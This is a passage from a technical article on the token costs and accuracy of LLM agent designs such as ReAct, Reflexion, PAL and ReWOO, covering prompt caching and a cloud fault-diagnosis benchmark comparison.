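The ReAct agent started every puzzle with no experience, so the comparison with it measures the value of practice as well as of notes. A fairer comparison is with an agent that had also practised but retrieved records of its past attempts instead of notes on the lessons learned. That agent solved 62.9% of the catapult puzzles. The records added 6,500 tokens to each attempt, compared with 2,400 for the notes.

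### What each scheme costs

A language model that a developer reaches through a web service typically keeps no memory between calls, so a ReAct agent has to send its whole context again at every step. If the prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *s* tokens, the first call reads *P* tokens, the second reads *P* + *s*, and the last of *n* calls reads *P* + (*n* − 1)*s*. The total is

*nP* + *s* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

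With *P* = 2,000, *s* = 150 and *n* = 20, the total is 40,000 + 28,500 = 68,500 tokens. Doubling *n* to 40 steps nearly triples the total, to 197,000, because the second term grows with the square of *n*. Xu and colleagues derive a more detailed version of this formula.

PAL needs only one call. With a prompt of the same length, it reads 2,000 tokens and writes one short program.

Reflexion multiplies the actor's cost by the number of trials, *K*, and adds evaluation and reflection:

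*K* × (cost of one trial) + (*K* − 1) × (cost of one reflection) + cost of evaluation

The agent reflects after every trial except the last, when it no longer needs to. Over three trials of 20 steps each, the actor would read 205,500 tokens. If each reflection call read a 2,000-token prompt and a 3,000-token trajectory, the two calls would add 10,000 tokens. The actor also rereads the reflections at every step, which adds a little more. Evaluation uses tokens if the evaluator is another model, but not if it is a rule or a test suite.

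Reported token counts for ReAct are of the same order as the formula predicts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma et al.) reports that its agents read about 14 million tokens and wrote about 150,000 over 134 ALFWorld games, or roughly 104,000 read and 1,100 written per game. With *P* = 2,000 and *s* = 150, the formula gives about the same number of tokens read for a game of 26 or 27 steps, a plausible length for ALFWorld. This is only a rough check, because the paper doesn't give the real values of *P* and *s*. But the agents read over 90 times as many tokens as they wrote, which fits the explanation that most of what they read was the same text sent again.

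Reducing the number of steps cuts total tokens by a larger percentage. Wang and colleagues found that tasks took up to 30% fewer steps with Python actions. If each step stayed the same length, going from 20 steps to 14 would cut the total by 39%, from 68,500 tokens to 41,650, but a step that contains a program may be longer. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* mentions reports from Anthropic and Cloudflare of large token savings when a model calls outside tools through code, but neither company tested this on a coding benchmark.

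Another way to save tokens is to plan every tool call in advance, as ReWOO does, with placeholders for results the model doesn't have yet. After the tools have run, the model reads all the results and answers. On HotpotQA, ReWOO used about 2,000 tokens per question and ReAct about 9,800, with similar accuracy (42.4% and 40.8%). But a ReWOO agent can't choose a new search after seeing a useless result. If the search for the bridge returned the page about the town, the calculator would have no length to use.

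### How caching changes the bill

Prompt caching makes repeated text much cheaper. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them if the next prompt starts with exactly the same text. Caching suits ReAct because each call starts with the full text of the previous one.

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing a token for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times that price on most models. Of the 68,500 tokens in the example, 4,850 are new when the agent first sends them and 63,650 are repeats. The bill is therefore equivalent to

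4,850 × 1.25 + 63,650 × 0.1 ≈ 12,400 tokens

This is 18% of the uncached cost. On Claude Fable 5.2, where reading a stored token costs 0.025 times the normal price, it falls to 11%, and the input would cost about 6 cents with caching and 55 cents without it. If the agent wrote 1,000 tokens, they would cost another 4 cents, so caching would raise output from a small part of the bill to about 40% of it. The cost of repeated text still grows with the square of the number of steps, but each repeated token costs much less.

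Measured savings are somewhat smaller. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on research tasks that required repeated web searches. Caching lowered the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from the 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions at the start of each prompt. Caching the full context made GPT-4o take 8.8% longer to start responding, while caching only the instructions cut that time by 30.9%.

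Caching works only above a minimum prompt length, typically 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, so some models wouldn't cache a 2,000-token prompt at first. It also fails if the early part of the prompt changes, so Lumer and colleagues warn against putting the current time there. For the same reason, deleting a failed action or an old thought from the middle of the record means paying the higher price again for everything after it. In Reflexion, a new reflection should come after the exemplars, so the exemplars stay in the cache from one trial to the next.

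### A comparison on the same model

The ReAct and Reflexion scores given earlier for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo allow some direct comparison. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) offers a better-controlled comparison of related designs, but it doesn't include PAL. In this benchmark, an agent investigates a recorded fault in one of two online systems, a shop or a train-ticket service, and must name both the faulty component and the type of fault.

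The researchers used GLM-5.1 throughout and allowed every agent up to 50 diagnostic tool calls. Plan-and-Execute makes a plan, has a ReAct agent carry it out, and revises the plan as evidence comes in. The Reflection agent reviews its proposed diagnosis against the evidence and can investigate further. Unlike Reflexion, it works within a single attempt, so it has no resets or outside verdict. Codex and OpenCode are general coding agents that the researchers connected to the same diagnostic tools.

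| Method | Shop: correct (%) | Shop: complete evidence (%) | Shop: tokens per case | Tickets: correct (%) | Tickets: complete evidence (%) | Tickets: tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 81 | 68 | 55,000 | 55 | 38 | 129,000 |
| Plan-and-Execute | 76 | 64 | 60,000 | 62 | 50 | 127,000 |
| Reflection | 84 | 68 | 77,000 | 57 | 36 | 231,000 |
| Codex | 86 | 83 | 126,000 | 67 | 81 | 205,000 |
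| OpenCode | 84 | 81 | 106,000 | 63 | 71 | 361,000 |

Reviewing the diagnosis raised accuracy by only 3 points on the shop and 2 on the ticket service, but used 39% and 78% more tokens than ReAct. The agent also didn't collect complete evidence more often. A vote among several ReAct runs might have done as well with the same number of tokens, but the study didn't test one.

Codex was the most accurate on both systems, and on the ticket service it used fewer tokens than the Reflection agent. It made more diagnostic calls than ReAct (11.9 versus 7.4 on the shop) and collected complete evidence much more often. Investigating further therefore seems to have been a better use of tokens than review. But Codex also differs from the ReAct agent in how it manages its context and organises its work, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

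The ReAct agents often stopped too early. The researchers read 100 attempts in which three other models reached the right diagnosis with incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source, and in another 22 it guessed from evidence that could have fitted other faults. ReAct lets the model decide when to stop, and these agents usually happened to be right.

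Some wrong diagnoses started from an accurate observation. For example, an agent might test a connection using the wrong port number, then treat the resulting failure as a symptom of the fault it was investigating.
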